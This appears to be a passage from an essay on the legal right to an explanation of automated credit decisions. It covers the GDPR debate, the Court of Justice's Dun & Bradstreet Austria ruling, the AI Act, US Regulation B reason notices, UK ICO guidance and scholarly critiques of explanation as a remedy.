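Only the recital mentions an explanation of the decision, and recitals guide the interpretation of EU law without creating duties of their own. In 2016 Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman wrote that the GDPR would create a right to explanation. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi (2017), in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist*, replied that it created only a limited "right to be informed". They had a good textual argument. Articles 13 and 14, which set out what an organisation must tell people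 when it collects their data, use the same words as Article 15. No decision has been made at that point, so the words seem to mean a general account of how the system works.

Selbst and Powles (2017), in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation*, argued that the right to explanation is real, though they conceded that no single provision bears that label. They argued that the information a person receives must be meaningful to her and should at least enable her to exercise her rights. A general description of a bank's methods would not help an applicant contest a particular refusal.

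### Dun & Bradstreet Austria

The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, took up the question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract on the basis of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to give her meaningful information about the logic involved. Dun & Bradstreet went to court, claiming that a trade secret protected everything it had not already told her.

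The assessor lost in October 2019. It had told CK that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and the Austrian court found that this did not explain her score well enough. The assessor then provided nothing further, but the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that the assessor had complied.

CK then went to court herself to challenge the City's decision. The Vienna court appointed an expert, who said the assessor should disclose the data it had used about her, the mathematical formula, the value it gave her for each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. To let CK check this, the assessor should also provide a list of scores that the same rule had produced in the six months before and after hers. The court had reason to want a check because the information CK had received showed very good credit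 standing, while the real assessment had rated her as unable to pay €10 a month.

The Court of Justice held that Article 15(1)(h) gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the decision-making mechanism worked and of its result. It reasoned that the purpose of the information is to let people exercise their right to contest the decision, which they cannot do effectively without understanding the reasons for it. The ruling broadly vindicates Selbst and Powles, since the Court found the right in an article that their opponents had read more narrowly.

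According to the judgment, the assessor must explain concisely and intelligibly "the procedure and principles actually applied" to CK's data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would meet this standard. The complexity of the processing does not excuse the assessor from explaining it. The Court suggested that the Vienna court might accept an explanation of how far different personal data would have led to a different result. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell had proposed such counterfactual explanations in 2017, partly with the GDPR in mind.

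The Court also held that a company cannot refuse an explanation simply because it believes the explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data. The company must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests involved and decides how much the person may see. The GDPR therefore does not allow a rule like Austria's, which generally denied access when it would compromise a trade secret.

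### How the judgment compares with "factual, direct, and clear"

Clarity is the judgment's strictest requirement. The expert's list would have been factual and direct, but few customers could have used the formula. The Court ruled out disclosing the formula in place of an explanation, but not disclosing it alongside one.

It also requires the explanation to be factual, because the assessor must describe the procedure it "actually applied". If the real assessment differed from the equal weighting CK was told about, the assessor has to explain the difference. But the Court did not order the disclosures the expert had proposed so that CK could check the information herself. An authority or court can demand the underlying material, so she may have to rely on one of them to find out whether the explanation is true.

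The judgment is less definite about directness. In one passage the Court says that the person must be able to understand which of her data the company used. The Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that she must also understand how the company used them. A list of inputs would not tell the loan applicant whether her debt, her postcode or anything else on the form had mattered. It would also fit badly with the Court's statement that people need to understand the reasons for a decision before they contest it.

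A counterfactual would be more direct, but the bank could mention her debt and leave out her postcode. The judgment does not say how many variations a company must report. If the purpose is to let people contest decisions, the bank should have to include the postcode, but a court may have to decide this.

The bank also cannot withhold an explanation on the grounds that nobody there understands the model. The OECD asks for an account of an output only "where feasible and useful", but under the GDPR a bank that cannot explain its automated refusals is breaking the law. It may still use an opaque model if it can find out what affects the model's decisions, for instance by running altered applications through it. Otherwise, it must use a model that people can read.

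These duties apply only when the decision is solely automated. In its *SCHUFA* judgment of December 2023, the Court interpreted this broadly, holding that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it. But if a loan officer really weighs each case herself, the applicant may lose the right to an explanation under Article 15(1)(h). A bank could therefore owe the applicant less information if it strengthened human control over its decisions.

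In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 as a list of circumstances in which organisations may rely solely on automated processing. The proposal would allow a bank to call an automated decision necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. It would keep the rights to human intervention and to contest the decision. Organisations could also more easily refuse access requests made for purposes other than data protection. That could affect the right to explanation, since people obtain explanations through access requests.

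### The AI Act

The EU's AI Act places separate duties on the companies that supply high-risk systems, which include those that assess people's creditworthiness, and on the organisations that use them. Article 13 requires suppliers to make a system transparent enough for its users to interpret the output, and to provide instructions covering its accuracy, known risks and, where appropriate, its performance for particular groups. The instructions must also describe any technical means of explaining outputs "where applicable", but this wording does not require every system to have them. Under Article 14, the people who oversee the system must be able to interpret its output, resist the tendency to rely on it too much, and override it.

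Articles 13 and 14 thus require information for the people on the officer's side, as Robbins would recommend, while Article 86 gives the applicant a right to an explanation. People can obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" from an organisation whose decision significantly affects them in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanations must cover the system's role in the procedure and the "main elements of the decision taken". The decision does not have to be solely automated, so the right still applies when an officer has really considered the applicant's case. Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide this right.

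Lawmakers postponed the high-risk rules in 2026. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Articles 13 and 14 are among the postponed rules. Article 86, which is in a different chapter, was due to apply from August 2026. But it depends on a system's classification as high-risk, so a loan applicant probably could not rely on it before December 2027.

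### Credit notices in the United States

American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that turns down a consumer must either state its specific principal reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. Saying that she failed to reach a qualifying score is not enough. The rule applies whether a person, a written formula or a neural network made the decision. This fits Robbins's view that the need for an explanation depends on the decision, not on whether AI made it.

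The regulation's official commentary says that the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender considered, but that the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. For example, the notice can say "length of residence" without saying that the period was too short. A factual, direct notice may therefore still leave an applicant unsure what to change.

The principal reasons can also depend on how the lender identifies them. For a points system, the commentary accepts two methods. The lender can compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average for people who only just passed, or with the average for all applicants. Suppose an applicant scores 20 points for debt and 15 for employment history. If people who only just passed average 30 and 28, she falls short by 10 on debt and 13 on employment, so employment comes first. If all applicants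 average 45 and 30, the shortfalls are 25 and 15, so debt comes first. Both notices would be acceptable, but she might act on them differently.

The federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau said in 2022 that lenders may not use complex algorithms if this prevents them from giving specific and accurate reasons. In 2023 it added that lenders may not pick the closest reason on its sample form if that was not the real reason. The Bureau withdrew dozens of guidance documents in May 2025 and is now less demanding of lenders in general. But the regulation itself requires specific reasons, so the duty to give them does not depend on guidance.

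### Process and outcome in the United Kingdom

The United Kingdom kept its own version of the GDPR, but the EU court's judgments no longer bind British courts. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 gives organisations more freedom to make solely automated decisions. They must still tell people about significant decisions of this kind and let them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

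The ICO divides explanations into two kinds. A process-based explanation shows that an organisation followed good practice in designing and using its system, and an outcome-based explanation gives the reasoning behind a particular decision. The ICO expects organisations to consider both, which removes the ambiguity in Floridi and colleagues' phrase "the decision-making process". The ICO also distinguishes six types of content, including the data used, the steps taken to ensure fairness, and who is responsible. The last of these should tell the applicant whom to contact for a human review, because even a good account of the reasons may be of little use to her if she doesn't know whom to ask.

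In its guidance, the ICO says the primary aim of explaining a decision is to justify the result to the person it affects. That is a strange aim, because an honest explanation may show that the result could not be justified. The ICO accepts elsewhere that an explanation may convince someone that the organisation treated her unfairly.

### Causes, reasons and reformulations

The legal scholar Mireille Hildebrandt argues in *Qualification and Quantification in Machine Learning* (2023) that computer scientists have misunderstood what the law needs. They try to explain what caused an output, while the law requires reasons that make a decision lawful. She imagines a judge who explains a murder conviction by saying that his wife has left him, his breakfast was bad and he is tired of listening to defendants. This may be a true account of the cause, but an appeal court will overturn the conviction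 unless there are also valid legal reasons. Because a court's decision is judged on its legal reasons, whatever the judge's motives, Hildebrandt rejects the argument that AI decisions need no explanation since people's real motives are hidden too.

The comparison works less well for a bank. A judge may convict only on grounds provided by law and must state them. A lender has much more discretion, though Hildebrandt rightly notes that it must still follow rules on fair dealing, data protection and discrimination. An applicant who suspects discrimination needs to know whether her postcode influenced the refusal, which is a question about causes. Hildebrandt allows for this, noting that an explanation of an automated decision can give the applicant evidence of unlawful bias. In an ordinary private lawsuit the applicant would have to prove her claim, but the GDPR requires the organisation to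 show that it processed her data lawfully.

She also argues that people need to understand how a system's designers turned a real problem into something measurable. A bank may want to know which borrowers are risky, but it trains its model on a substitute, such as who missed a payment in the first two years. Applicants could reasonably object to that choice, but they would not learn about it from even a perfect account of how the model calculated their scores.

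The sociologist Elena Esposito separates explanation from transparency in *Transparency versus explanation* (2021). She observes that people explain their decisions without revealing what happened in their brains. They restate the decision to suit the listener's question, and she thinks machines should do the same. Her view supports the Court's refusal to accept a formula as an explanation, and it fits the different needs of the officer and the applicant.

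But Esposito also says that a user's understanding of the explanation need not relate to the machine's processes. That goes too far when someone is contesting a decision. CK could understand the simple restatement "equal weighting", but the evidence suggested that it did not match the real assessment. An explanation can leave out most of the computation, but its account of the grounds for the decision has to be true.

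Esposito also worries that algorithmic explanations may be too precise. Lawyers and judges rely on some ambiguity to argue about how a rule applies to a new case. If the bank tells the applicant that the loan is "unaffordable", she can argue that most of her debts end next month. If it tells her that her ratio is 45 per cent and the limit is 40, she seems to have less to argue about. Yet the exact figures let her check for mistakes and ask why the limit is 40, so precision restricts her only if the bank or a court treats that limit as beyond question.

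### Whether explanation is the wrong remedy

Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale argued in their 2017 article *Slave to the Algorithm?* that a right to explanation is probably the wrong remedy for harm by algorithms. They develop the objection in a later paper, *Enslaving the Algorithm*, where they say that providing useful information about an algorithm's logic is more feasible than many people think but may create a "transparency fallacy", in which people seem to have a remedy that does little for them. They also argue that individual rights have long placed an unreasonable burden on ordinary people, who have to notice a problem, request the information, understand it and act on it. Edwards and Veale would give more attention to impact assessments, judicial review, and agencies that act on users' behalf.

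CK's case supports them. More than five years passed between the Austrian ruling in her favour and the judgment of the Court of Justice, which then returned the case to Vienna. Few people would persist for so long over a contract worth €10 a month. But courts throughout the EU must now follow the interpretation she obtained, so other people can benefit without repeating her lawsuit. An agency acting for many applicants could also use their individual explanations as evidence, for instance if dozens of explanations mentioned the same few postcodes.

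Babic and Cohen raise a different objection in *The Algorithmic Explainability "Bait and Switch"*. They argue that explainability should meet certain conditions before it becomes a moral or legal requirement, and that the prevailing methods often fail to meet them and perhaps cannot. This is a serious problem for a law that accepts any plausible output of a post-hoc method, but less serious for a rule that requires the bank to state what it actually relied on, since the bank can test that statement by rerunning the application.

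Impact assessments and audits could reveal discrimination that no single applicant would notice, and would help people who never complain. But an applicant whose file contains a wrong figure would still need to see it and reach someone with the authority to correct it.
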